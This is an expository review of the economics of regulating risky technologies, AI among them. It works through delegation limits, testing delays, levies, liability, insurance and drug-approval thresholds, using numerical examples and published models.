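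The payoffs from the worked example show how long the delays can be. Suppose both parties start with a 0.964 probability that the technology is safe, or odds of 27 to 1. Suppose also that proof arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year whether the technology is safe or dangerous, so a period without proof changes nobody's belief. The developer would launch immediately, while society would prefer to wait for proof.

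Let τ(t) be the launch date the regulator promises to a developer that reports proof of safety at date t. The developer is just willing to keep testing and tell the truth if

(1 − p) × 0.5 × 30 = r × τ′(t) × [10p − 30(1 − p)].

The left-hand side is the expected loss the developer avoids, per year of testing, by discovering a danger in time. The right-hand side is the loss from launching later, where τ′(t) is how fast the promised date moves back. When r is 10 percent, τ′ is 0.625, so each extra year of testing may postpone the launch by at most seven and a half months.

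Suppose the regulator will allow the launch after two years of testing if no proof has arrived either way. A developer that finds proof of safety on the first day must still wait nine months. If the regulator wants up to four years of testing, that wait doubles to 18 months. More testing makes the final decision more accurate, but the regulator has to act more slowly on what the developer learns. In this example the best limit is about two and a half years, which gives society an expected payoff of 7.3. An immediate launch would give it 6.4, and a regulator that saw the test results itself could achieve 8.0.

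Promising a launch without proof keeps the delays short. But if good news usually arrives faster than bad news, a long silence makes the developer pessimistic too, and eventually it would rather wait for proof. The regulator can then refuse any launch without proof, and needs delays only until the developer reaches that point. Escobar and Zhang (2019), in the working version of *Delegating Learning*, show that this stricter rule is better when a bad approval harms the regulator enough, or when the developer's own gains are small enough compared with its losses. They think it suits the FDA.

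In this model, a delay in drug review would be useful even if officials never read the application, because it makes a false claim less attractive. This is an unusual defence of slow reviews, since critics and defenders usually argue about how long officials need to check an application. The argument applies only to results that the regulator can't verify, as Escobar and Zhang acknowledge, so a regulator that gets better at checking trials should also get faster.

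The rule depends heavily on the regulator's commitment to it, which Escobar and Zhang assume. Once a developer has honestly reported proof of safety, both sides would gain from skipping the rest of the delay. But if developers expect the regulator to skip it, they will all report proof on the first day, whether or not they have it.

### Limits without a prior

All these limits depend on how likely the regulator thinks each situation is. The cap of 80,000 users, for instance, assumes that the best number of users is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100,000. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows the possible range but not the probabilities, and who wants to minimize the worst-case loss.

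A fixed limit then helps little. In the example where the developer wants 20,000 users too many, complete freedom loses 400 in every case. The cap of 80,000 also loses 400 in the worst case, for example when the best number is 100,000. He and colleagues prove that no fixed menu does better than either complete freedom or none. Complete freedom is best if the bias is less than half the range, and no freedom is best if it is more.

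The regulator can do better by choosing at random which limits to impose. Suppose the developer wants 50,000 more users than is best for society, and loss is the square of the error in thousands of users. The best fixed rules then have a worst-case loss of 50², or 2,500. The regulator could instead set the number at 25,000 with probability one third, and otherwise let the developer choose anything from 50,000 to 100,000. If the best number is 0, the losses are 625 and 2,500, and if it is 100,000, they are 5,625 and 0. The expected loss is 1,875 in both cases. Randomizing helps because the set number does badly when a large launch is best, while the developer's choice does badly when a small one is best.

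The best random rule has a low default that is always available, then a gap, then a range of larger numbers whose ends the regulator draws at random. In this example the default is about 41,000, and the developer is never allowed to choose a number between 41,000 and 59,000. When the best number is 0, the developer wants 50,000 and would choose any permitted number closer to 50,000 than the default is. The gap rules those numbers out, so the developer chooses 41,000. The worst-case loss falls to about 1,665. With a bias of 20,000, the best random rule lowers the worst-case loss only from 400 to 393, which hardly seems worthwhile.

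A lottery over permissions would be hard to defend in court, and a developer with an unlucky draw would want to apply again. He and colleagues describe a procedure that looks more like ordinary approval. The principal announces the smallest project it will consider above the default, the agent decides whether to apply, and the application succeeds with a fixed probability. They compare this to the stages through which companies approve large investments. The gap between the default and the smallest project considered may be the more practical part of the idea, because a regulator can allow only a small pilot or a full launch without randomizing, but the guarantee also depends on the randomness.

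*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) allows the bias to vary with the situation. Where the disagreement is small, the principal can let the agent decide, and it needs to randomise only where the disagreement is larger. Where the disagreement is largest, the principal treats all cases alike.

### From legislature to regulator

A legislature that sets up a safety agency has the same problem as a regulator overseeing a developer. It knows less than the agency, and it can hardly pay officials by results when those take years to appear and nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. So, like the regulator, it has to rely on limits, which it sets in law.

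Suppose that after reviewing a product, the agency's belief that the product is safe is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. A legislature that decided without the agency would put the probability of safety at 0.9, where a launch is worth zero to society. An agency with society's threshold of 0.9 would approve half the products, and the average gain per application would be 2.5. With a threshold of 0.85 or 0.95, the average gain would be 1.9. An agency that approved everything would add nothing. Delegation can therefore be worthwhile even when the agency's aims differ somewhat from society's, but the gain is larger when they are closer.

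Political scientists call this preference for similar aims the ally principle. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) found support for it in American legislation, where Congress gave agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency.

The principle can fail when the agency has to work to get its information. Officials who share the legislature's views but don't care much about the outcome may learn nothing. Sean Gailmard and John Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) argues that officials with strong policy views will invest in expertise if they get enough discretion to use it. A legislature may therefore have to accept some bias to get an agency that knows its subject.

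One common bias is towards caution. If an agency approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and officials may have to explain themselves at a hearing, whereas patients who would have benefited from a good drug it refused mostly never find out. If officials therefore act as if the harm from a bad approval were 190 instead of 90, their threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and society loses every launch that falls between the two thresholds.

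Sam Peltzman's 1973 study, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, is the classic attempt to measure this kind of loss. A 1962 law required American drug companies to prove that their drugs worked. He estimated that it more than halved the number of new drugs and saved patients little money on useless ones. Critics replied that new drugs were becoming rarer in other countries too, which makes it hard to say how much of the fall the law caused.

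When an agency is overcautious, the useful limit is on its freedom to refuse or delay approval. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to finish its reviews by target dates. But a deadline can rush officials into approving something they would otherwise have rejected. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed the data.

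Caution can also mean reacting too little to evidence of any kind. McGovern and colleagues consider an agent whose preferred action changes less with the situation than the principal's does. In their model, the best rule randomises even in the situation where the two agree completely, because an agent that could get the agreed middle option for certain would claim that nearly every case was a middling one.

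An agency may instead be too lenient because it serves the industry. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that this is the normal result, since a few firms with a lot at stake will organise more effectively than millions of consumers who each have little to lose. In the worked example, a fully captured agency would adopt the developer's threshold of 0.75. Since its beliefs are never below 0.8, it would approve everything, and the legislature would in effect have delegated the decision to the developer.

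Capture is hard to recognise from outside. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows that an agency can favour the first firms to enter a market even when it is only learning about products and responding to patients. A legislature that mistakes this for capture may tighten the limits on an agency that was doing its job. It may also be unable to tell whether an agency is too cautious or too lenient, and these problems need opposite remedies. A deadline for decisions helps with a cautious agency but hurries a captured one into more bad approvals.

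The legislature may know the direction of the bias but not its size. In that case, He and colleagues find that the random rule designed for the largest bias the legislature thinks possible still gives the best guarantee.

Legislation can also provide the commitment that a regulator lacks. The minimum testing period and the delays after good news both fail if developers expect the regulator to change the rule later. A regulator can't change a period fixed by law, but this also means it has to wait for the legislature to shorten the period when better tests arrive.

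## Can payments or penalties make a developer stop in time?

Guo's funder has no money to offer, so it relies on a deadline, but other principals can pay or charge developers. A drug company can promise its scientists a bonus for a working drug, and a regulator can charge a company for launching a product or for the damage the product does. These payments and charges can influence choices the principal never sees, such as how hard someone works or how carefully they test.

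### What hidden effort costs a funder

Take a researcher whose project has a 0.6 chance of being good. A year of work costs the researcher 1 in effort. It has a 50 percent chance of success if the project is good and none if it is bad. The funder sees whether the project succeeds but not whether the researcher works, and the researcher has no money to pay the funder. (Economists call the problem of hidden effort moral hazard.)

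In the first year the chance of success is 0.3, so a bonus of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, just covers the effort. If that year's work doesn't succeed, the belief that the project is good falls to 0.43 and the chance of success in the second year falls to 0.21, so the bonus needed to cover the effort rises to 4.7.

But if the funder offers 3.3 in the first year and 4.7 in the second, the researcher is better off doing nothing in the first year. Without a failure to lower it, the researcher's belief is still 0.6 at the start of the second year. Effort that costs 1 then brings a 0.3 chance of 4.7, which is worth 1.4. To remove the incentive to wait, the funder has to offer 4.7 in both years (assuming that nobody discounts the future). If the funder wants three years of work, the bonus rises to 7.3 in all three, because it must be large enough to motivate a researcher who has failed twice.

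| Years of work the funder wants | Bonus for success in any year | Expected cost of effort | Funder's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.25 | 3.85 |

If a success is worth 10 to the funder, the third year is worthwhile because it adds 0.075 to the chance of success, a gain of 0.75, which is more than the 0.55 of effort it takes. But it also adds 1.75 to the expected payment, so the funder stops after two years, which is too early. The researcher here only wants the money, unlike Guo's, who wanted to go on for too long because success brought its own rewards.

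### When the researcher's ability is hidden too

The loss disappears if the researcher can buy the project, paying the funder a fee at the start and receiving the full 10 for a success. The researcher would then work for exactly as long as the work was worthwhile. If the funder could see the researcher's effort, it could instead reimburse each year of work.

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies researchers who can pay such a fee but differ in ability, which only they know. It proves that neither hidden ability nor hidden effort causes a loss on its own. When both are hidden, able researchers still work for the efficient time, but the funder usually makes less able ones stop too early.

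The example needs only a small change to show why. Let an able researcher succeed on a good project with probability 0.5 a year, and a less able one with probability 0.3. It is efficient for the able researcher to give up after three years without success and for the less able one to give up after four. (Ability can work in either direction. An able researcher is more likely to succeed next year if the project is good, but each failure is also stronger evidence that the project is bad.)

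To keep the less able researcher working for four years, the funder must offer a bonus of 9.8. The researcher expects to gain 1.35 from this contract, which the funder can take back through the fee. But an able researcher who signed the same contract would expect to gain 2.90 and keep 1.55 after the fee. The funder must therefore let able researchers earn at least 1.55 from the contract meant for them. If the less able researcher's contract lasts only two years, this minimum falls to 1.06. When half of all researchers are able, the two-year contract is best for the funder.

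Halac and colleagues point out that a better pool of researchers can therefore produce fewer successes. If the share of able researchers in this example rises from 50 to 60 percent, the funder stops funding the less able ones, because funding them means overpaying the able ones, who now make up more of the pool. The overall chance of success falls from about 42 percent to just under 32 percent.

Learning is also part of the problem, because if everybody knew the project was good, the funder could in some cases again get the efficient amount of work. With discounting, the bonuses for less able researchers rise over time, since a researcher who puts off the work also puts off the reward. The funder can get the same result by paying an advance and demanding money back for failure. Halac and colleagues compare this to publishers, who may ask authors to return an advance if they miss a book deadline.

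### Good and bad news that only the researcher sees

In the models discussed so far, the funder sees everything except effort and ability. In Li's model, the scientist may also privately find proof that the project is promising, and may hide it to keep earning large bonuses.

In one of Li's examples, a project is promising with probability 0.75. Each period of work costs the scientist 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5 if the project is promising and 0.1 if it isn't. Work on a promising project also has a 0.1 chance of producing the finding. If the company could see the finding, it would offer a success bonus of 3.68 for three periods and cut it to 2 as soon as the finding arrived, because the scientist would then know that the chance of success was 0.5 and would work for 2. But a scientist who hides the finding has a 0.5 chance of earning 3.68, which is worth 1.84, compared with 1 under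 the lower bonus.

Li proves that the company can do no better than to ignore reports and announce one schedule of bonuses in advance. In the example, the bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for the first three periods, and 2 from then on. After the third period, only a scientist with a finding thinks it worthwhile to continue, so the company doesn't need to ask whether there is one. The bonuses can start slightly lower because a scientist who makes a finding in the first period has two more periods in which to collect generous bonuses at good odds.

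The schedule remains optimal even if the scientist can prove the finding with a laboratory record, since the scientist could still withhold the record. The schedule resembles how the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, pays for projects. Its staff read annual progress reports to decide whether a project continues, but they generally set each year's amount when they make the award.

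The funder's problem is easier when work can reveal that a project is bad. Suppose a project has a 0.6 chance of being good, and each period of work succeeds with probability 0.3 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. Each period of work on a bad project also has a 0.4 chance of showing the scientist that it is bad. A period with neither success nor bad news makes the project more likely to be good, so the bonus that just covers the scientist's effort falls from 4.5 in the first period to 4.3 in the second and 4.1 in the third.

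A scientist who shirks in the first period doesn't get the reassurance of having worked without bad news, and would expect only 0.95 from the second period's bonus for effort that costs 1. A scientist who learns that the project is bad has a one in ten chance of success and stops at once. Li proves that such bonuses achieve the efficient outcome without paying the scientist more than the effort costs. The result requires that the absence of bad news is reassuring and that work on a project known to be bad is a waste.

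In other bad-news problems, the principal may want more testing than is efficient. In *Learning from Failures* (Khalil, Lawarree and Rodivilov, 2020), a company hires someone to test whether a product will be expensive to make, and then to make it. Only the person hired knows how good the tests are. In the numerical example, the cost is either 0.5 or 5. After six tests that find no problem, a good tester expects a cost of about 1.2 and a poor tester about 2.2, so a good tester who pretends to be a poor one can overcharge by about 1. After fifteen such tests, both are fairly sure the cost is low, and the difference is only 0.3. Extra tests can therefore save the company more in overpayment than they cost.

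Li's bad-news result does not carry over to a developer that is watching for accidents, even though silence reassures the developer as it does Li's scientist. The scientist gets only the funder's payments from the project, and stops when those are no longer worth the effort. A developer at a belief of 0.8 expects to gain 2 from a launch even without payment, so to stop it the regulator has to make it give up something it wants.

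The regulator could pay any developer that shelves its technology. If it offered 6, a developer would launch only if 40p − 30 was at least 6, which requires a belief p of at least 0.9. But developers with a belief of 0.6, who would have shelved the technology anyway, would also claim the payment. Other firms might start hopeless projects just to collect it.

### Shrinking a firm that has accidents

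A principal can penalize a developer that is already operating by shrinking its business, as well as financially. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) study a manager who can take unseen precautions to reduce the risk of rare but very large losses. Their 2008 slides, *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, give industrial hazards, medical errors and bad bank loans as examples. The manager cannot pay for a large loss, so the principal's main threat is to withhold future pay.

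A simplified example shows how this leads to a smaller firm. Suppose a manager runs ten plants and would save 1 a year at each by neglecting precautions. Neglect would add 0.5 accidents a year across the firm, however many plants it has, because a larger firm has larger accidents, not more frequent ones. Neglecting all ten plants would save the manager 10 a year, so taking precautions is worthwhile only if each accident costs the manager at least 20 in promised pay, or 2 per plant. If the firm has promised the manager 30, an accident leaves only 10. That is too little to make the manager take care of ten plants but enough for five, so the firm closes the other five. A second accident would use up the remaining 10, and the firm would have to close.

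In the best contract that Biais and colleagues find, the firm invests in growth only after a long enough period without losses, and pays the manager only if the good record continues. A loss stops the payments, further losses stop investment, and repeated losses shrink the firm. Everyone knows that a manager under this contract takes every precaution, so the losses are bad luck, but if the firm didn't penalize them, the manager would have less reason to be careful.

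A regulator could treat a developer in the same way, letting it serve more customers after a clean period and fewer after an accident. The threat would work even on a developer with little cash, as long as its permission to operate was valuable. It would fail if the developer had published its model's weights, because nobody could shrink the deployment. It would also fail if the developer could conceal accidents, so the regulator would need to require the developer to report them.

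### A levy on launching

In the worked example, the developer launches at a belief of 0.75 and society would prefer 0.9. Let the regulator charge a levy F for launching, which the developer pays whether or not anything goes wrong. The developer's expected payoff becomes

40p − 30 − F,

which is zero at p = (30 + F)/40. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives F = 6.

| Belief that the technology is safe | Developer's payoff without the levy | Developer's payoff with the levy | Society's payoff |
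|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | −6 | −15 |
| 0.80 | +2 | −4 | −10 |
| 0.90 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +8 | +2 | +5 |

The last column leaves out the levy because it only moves money from the developer to the public. A dangerous launch causes a loss of 90, of which the developer bears 30 and other people bear 60. At a belief of 0.9, a launch has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm to other people is 6, the same as the levy.

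The regulator can use the levy without knowing what each developer believes. Suppose half of the developers have a belief of 0.8 and half have a belief of 0.95. Without a levy, the regulator can do no better than refuse them all. With the levy, those at 0.8 stay out and those at 0.95 pay and launch, so society gains an average of 2.5 per developer.

The levy also corrects the timing when the developer can keep testing at no cost. It turns a gain of 10 and a loss of 30 into a gain of 4 and a loss of 36, so the loss is nine times the gain, as it is for society. A patient developer that would have launched after 5.0 years of testing without an accident now waits the full 7.2 years.

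To set the levy, the regulator must know before the launch how much society and the developer each stand to gain and lose. A levy based on the wrong stakes moves the threshold to the wrong place. The regulator must also know why the developer's loss is only 30. If 30 is all the money the developer has, it pays the levy out of that 30 and still loses no more than 30 in a disaster. Its threshold is then 30/(40 − F), and the levy F has to be 6.67.

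### Why the largest penalty still leaves too little testing

Even a correct levy is not enough when tests cost money, as they usually do. With the levy, the developer's payoff from a launch is always 0.4 times society's, so the two agree on whether to launch given the existing evidence. But the developer pays the whole cost of gathering more evidence. At a belief of 0.95, a test that detects any danger would save society an expected loss of 4.5 (5 percent of 90) and the developer 1.8 (5 percent of 36). If the test costs 3, the developer skips it even though it would benefit society.

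*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) studies the same problem with penalties instead of a levy. In the model, a firm pays to gather evidence about a product gradually, then launches or abandons it. The regulator can impose a penalty only if the product does damage, and cannot take more than the firm can pay. In the worked example, a launch earns the firm 10, and a dangerous product also does damage of 100. The firm can pay at most 40 of this, so it loses at most 30.

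They prove that even if the firm always has to pay the maximum, it launches on weaker evidence than society would want. The proof compares the two payoffs. With the numbers above,

society's payoff from launching = 2.5 × (firm's payoff from launching − 6).

Subtracting 6 makes a launch less attractive, so a party with the lower payoff would want better evidence before launching. Multiplying by 2.5 raises the stakes while the cost of testing stays the same, so more testing is worthwhile. Society wants more evidence than the firm for both reasons, and the levy of 6 removes only the first difference.

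The proof requires the ratio of damage to benefit for society to be higher than the ratio of maximum penalty to profit for the firm. Here the ratios are 10 and 4. The product can be worth more to society than to the firm, as long as this condition holds.

The regulator can get more testing by charging firms that tested thoroughly less than the maximum penalty. Suppose, at a belief of 0.9, a test costs 2 and catches half of all dangerous products. Launching without the test is worth nothing to society, and launching only if the product passes is worth 2.5. With a flat penalty of 40, the firm expects 6 if it skips the test and 5.5 if it tests, so it skips the test. If the penalty is reduced to 20 for tested products only, the firm expects 6.5 from testing, so it tests. The drawback is that victims of a tested product receive 20 instead of 40, although testing halves the number of dangerous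 launches.

In Poggi and Strulovici's model, the penalty can fall in steps as the evidence gets stronger. This schedule can make firms test more than they would under a flat penalty set at the maximum. Firms with riskier products always gather more evidence before launching, because a lower penalty is worth most to a firm that thinks it may have to pay one. If the regulator instead charged a launch fee that depended on the evidence but not on any damage, firms with riskier products could gather less evidence than the others. Good test results are harder to get for a riskier product, so its developer might prefer to pay a higher fee and launch on weaker evidence.

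The firm also doesn't need to tell the regulator anything in advance. Poggi and Strulovici prove that a single schedule based on the evidence the firm had when it launched can achieve whatever a regulator could achieve by offering firms a choice of contracts. This is convenient because a firm would otherwise have to sign a contract before it knew whether it would ever have a product to launch.

A court does something similar when it asks whether a company knew, or should have known, that its product was dangerous. Poggi and Strulovici cite a 2019 California case against Sherwin-Williams and other paint makers over lead paint, which had harmed people for decades before the 1978 ban. The model assumes that the regulator can find out exactly how strong the evidence was at launch, but in a case like this, a court may have to establish that many years later from the company's own files.

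### When the developer honestly disagrees

A developer with enough money to pay for all the harm may still launch too early because it underestimates the risk. Suppose the developer in the worked example owes the full damage of 100, so its payoffs are the same as society's. If the regulator puts the probability of safety at 0.8 and the developer at 0.95, the developer expects to gain 5 and launches, although the regulator expects a loss of 10.

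Whether this is a failure depends on where the 0.95 comes from. If the developer has seen better evidence, the launch is good and liability has worked as intended. In the latest version of their paper, from May 2026, Guerreiro and colleagues assume the developer has no better evidence and is simply more optimistic. They judge every outcome by society's beliefs.

A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs works like full liability. It achieves the best outcome if everyone has the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects to pay too little tax, so it releases too much. A developer that is certain there will be no harm ignores the tax completely.

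A tax on expected harm, due at release, avoids this because the regulator uses its own estimate. In their model, the release also harms the developer, and an optimist underestimates that harm as well. The tax per user therefore has to be

N × hₛ + χ × (hₛ − h_d),

where hₛ and h_d are the harm to each household that society and the developer expect, N is the number of households, and χ is the developer's exposure relative to that of a household. The second part is larger for more optimistic developers, and the regulator can only ask them for h_d.

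In the worked example, a developer can lower its tax enough to launch by understating its belief. Suppose the regulator's belief is 0.89, so that society expects to lose 1 from a launch. The developer's true belief is 0.98, and it expects to gain 9.2 before tax. A tax of 10.2 would leave the developer with society's payoff of −1, so it would not launch. But if the developer claims to believe 0.89, the regulator calculates the developer's expected gain as only 5.6 and charges 6.6. The developer then launches and expects a profit of 2.6.

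An optimistic developer also tests on too many people, because it overestimates the chance of good results and a profitable release. A correct tax on the test would also have to be adjusted for the developer's beliefs. A single tax rate for all developers can at best get the average test size right.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users instead. If the regulator thinks the expected harm is low enough, it permits a full release immediately. Otherwise, it allows a test on a limited number of users. Everyone sees the results, and the regulator then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

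The limit on the test comes from weighing the information it may produce against the expected harm to society from each extra user. Suppose there are a million households, a test on 100,000 would certainly be informative, and a test on a smaller number μ is informative with probability √(μ/100,000). The best number of users is then

100,000 × (5Λ)²,

where Λ is the expected future benefit of having the information, per household, divided by the expected net cost of each test user. If Λ is 0.1 for society, the limit is 25,000 users, and there is an even chance of learning something. A developer whose own ratio was 0.15 would choose about 56,000.

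Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each uses its full allowance. The regulator gets the test it wants without asking developers what they believe. It also doesn't have to commit to later decisions in advance, because at each stage it does what it then thinks best. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this approach achieves the best outcome in their model, even when the developer's taxes cannot exceed its revenue. Under that tax cap, taxes on actual harm fail for both the test and the final release, while taxes on expected harm fail only for the test.

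This is a strong result, but it follows largely from assuming the developer knows nothing useful that the regulator doesn't. If a developer's confidence came from real evidence, a limit based only on the regulator's beliefs would ignore that evidence.

The result also assumes that the product is fixed. In their 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose how far to go beyond existing technology, and concluded that testing and approval did not guarantee the best outcome. The regulator could reject a product that was too ambitious, but it couldn't make the developer build a better one.

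### What liability does well

A developer that expects to be liable for harm has a reason to choose a safer design, even if no regulator ever looks at the alternatives. The 2023 version by Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favoured combining liability with testing. If tests were cheap, mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers could not pay for all the harm.

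Full liability also requires less information than the levy. The court has to know how much harm occurred, but not what the developer stood to gain. Under full liability, the developer has the same stakes as society, so it has the right incentive to pay for tests and the right threshold for launching. It can also use everything it knows in making these decisions. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce the damages. They add that courts may find it hard to measure the harm from AI or to trace it to a particular model.

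If the firm cannot pay, the law can require it to carry insurance. In the worked example, the firm would need cover for the 60 that it can't pay. A fair premium would be 6 at a belief of 0.9, the same as the levy, but 3 at 0.95 and 12 at 0.8. The firm's expected payoff would then be 40p − 30 − 60(1 − p), or 100p − 90, which is the same as society's.

This works only if the insurer can judge the risk about as well as the developer can. The insurer has a good reason to try, because it has to pay for its mistakes. But insurers find AI risk hard to price, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

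Liability also compensates victims after harm has happened, which bans and test requirements cannot do. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI policy has focused too much on prevention and neglected who should be responsible for harm and what compensation is fair. The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive but never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive.

The right amount of liability may depend on how the developer releases the product. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers AI that could also help attackers and is released with an initial period of exclusive access that shuts them out. A longer period supports higher liability, because the stronger incentives can take effect before attackers get access. When exposure to attack is low, full liability is best if the period is long enough. But everyone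 else waiting to use the product loses out from the delay, and if that loss is large, a shorter period with partial liability can be better.

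## How should approval depend on the developer's own tests?

A developer will pay for many tests to get permission to sell its product. It also sees the results as they come in and can drop the product at any time, so if a regulator asks for too much evidence, the developer may not test at all.

Suppose the developer in the worked example starts with a belief of 0.6 that the technology is safe and can buy tests for 0.7 each. A test goes well with probability 3/4 if the technology is safe and 1/4 if it is dangerous, so each good result triples the odds on safety and each bad one divides them by three. Everyone sees the results, and the regulator allows the launch once the belief reaches a threshold.

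### Why the threshold should fall

If one party both paid for the tests and decided on the launch, it would launch once its confidence in the technology rose to a fixed upper threshold and give up once it fell to a fixed lower one. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out this rule in the 1940s. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, proves that a fixed upper threshold is no longer optimal when a regulator sets it and the developer can quit.

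In the example, the best fixed threshold is 0.976, which the developer reaches with three more good results than bad ones. The developer keeps testing when there is one more bad result than good (a belief of one third) and gives up when there are two more. With any higher threshold, the developer would give up as soon as bad results outnumbered good ones. Under the best threshold, society's expected payoff from launches is 4.2.

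The regulator can do better by starting with a threshold of 0.999 and lowering it to 0.976 only once bad results outnumber good ones. Developers whose tests go well then have to produce stronger evidence, while those whose tests go badly still have a reason to continue. Society's expected payoff from launches rises to 5.0. Lowering the threshold does no harm in these cases, because the developer would otherwise have abandoned the project and a launch at 0.976 is still worth 7.6 to society.

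McClellan's general rule works the same way. The threshold stays fixed until the developer is about to quit. After that, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the threshold falls just enough to keep the developer testing. It doesn't rise again if the results improve. When the evidence is bad enough, the regulator lets the developer quit.

As a result, products approved after long testing are more often bad. In the example, about one in 1,000 launches at 0.999 is dangerous, compared with one in 40 at 0.976. In a 2017 draft, McClellan found this pattern in FDA data, where longer clinical trials were associated with more mistaken approvals. Drugs that are hard to assess could also produce this pattern. McClellan also points to Alzheimer's disease, where the FDA dropped one of its criteria for a successful trial after many drugs had failed and companies were losing interest. That case involved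 several drugs, while his model has only one.

### Who should decide when there is enough evidence?

McClellan's regulator can commit to its rule and bears less of the cost of testing than the developer. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) compare arrangements that give the regulator and the developer different powers, and match these arrangements to the history of American drug regulation.

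Early in the twentieth century, a drug company could stop testing whenever it liked, and doctors accepted or rejected its drug based on the evidence the company presented. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, let the FDA ask for more evidence. The 1962 law that Peltzman studied let the agency set standards before the research began. The table applies these arrangements, and the falling threshold, to the example.

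| Arrangement | Belief needed for launch | Society's payoff from launches | Average cost of tests | Society's payoff after test costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses when to make a single request | 0.931 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Regulator can always ask for another test | Never reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold, set in advance | 0.976 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Stricter fixed threshold | 0.992 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
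| Falling threshold | 0.999, then 0.976 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

A developer that makes a single request for approval stops testing as soon as the regulator would rather approve than refuse. A regulator that can always ask for more tests will do so, because it loses nothing by asking. The developer expects this and never starts testing. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, delay reduces payoffs, so the result is less extreme, but the regulator still demands too much testing and the developer gives up too early. Both sides gain if the regulator commits to a lower standard.

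The ranking changes in the last column because the falling threshold leads developers to run tests that cost more than they are worth to society. A regulator that counted testing costs would set a fixed threshold of 0.992 and offer no second chance. Henry and Ottaviani similarly find that a planner who counts research costs may want a stricter standard, to discourage long testing of unpromising drugs.

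They also find that when tests or delay are costly enough, society often does better if the developer decides when to stop testing. The developer then persists for longer after bad results and gets approval sooner after good ones. But this finding counts the developer's profit as a benefit in addition to the drug's effect on patients, even when the drug is bad. In the worked example, society's payoff already includes the developer's gain, and letting the developer decide gives the worst outcome in the table.

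The regulator may not need a formal commitment to the falling threshold. Henry and Ottaviani assume that each side's behaviour depends only on the current evidence. McClellan lets behaviour also depend on the worst evidence so far, and finds that the regulator can then keep to the falling threshold even if it is free to change it.

### A fast track that can end badly

A developer often knows something about its technology before official tests start, perhaps from laboratory or animal studies. But if the regulator approved confident developers faster, less confident ones would again exaggerate their confidence.

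McClellan's solution is a fast track with a penalty. A developer that reports high confidence in its technology starts with a low approval threshold and a failure level. If the evidence falls to that level, the developer can keep testing, but the threshold jumps above where it started. The new threshold is high enough that a developer that had exaggerated its confidence would quit at once. An honest developer may continue, and the threshold falls again as the evidence reaches new lows.

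The penalty works because developers disagree about how likely they are to incur it. Suppose the fast track leads to approval once good results outnumber bad ones by three, and ends if bad results outnumber good ones. A developer with a belief of 0.9 expects to fail with probability 0.39, compared with 0.59 for a developer with a belief of 0.6. The regulator can therefore deter the second developer while harming the first less.

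The regulator does have to commit to this rule, because it would want to drop the higher threshold once it had told the two apart. The FDA's expedited programmes share some of these features. They require less evidence, and the agency can remove a drug from them if trial results are disappointing.

Expensive tests can also help the regulator by deterring developers that privately expect to fail. McClellan sees this as a reason to make drug companies pay for their own trials.

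### Why the standard of proof depends on profit

Regulators usually express a threshold as a significance level, which limits the chance that a useless product passes by luck. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows that regulators cannot judge this limit without knowing how profitable approval is.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and a drug that does nothing has a 5 percent chance of passing. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to earn $5 million from a trial, for an expected net loss of $5 million, so it doesn't run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the company can expect to earn $50 million, for an expected net gain of $40 million, so it does. Suppose also that there are 20 useless drugs for every good one, and good drugs pass 80 percent of the time. If every company runs a trial,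 56 percent of the approved drugs are useless.

To keep useless drugs out, the regulator needs

chance that a useless drug passes ≤ cost of the trial / profit from approval,

which is 10 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who doesn't know how many useless drugs there are gets the best guarantee from rules that satisfy this condition, and only from those. If nearly every candidate is useless, any rule that makes them worth submitting does more harm than good.

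The paper applies the condition to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming trials cost $50 million in total. Dividing that cost by the chance that a useless drug passes by luck gives the profit at which submitting one becomes worthwhile.

| Evidence required | Chance that a useless drug passes | Profit at which submitting it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
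| One trial with a stricter standard | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | About $1 billion |

The last standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial that succeeded and one that didn't.

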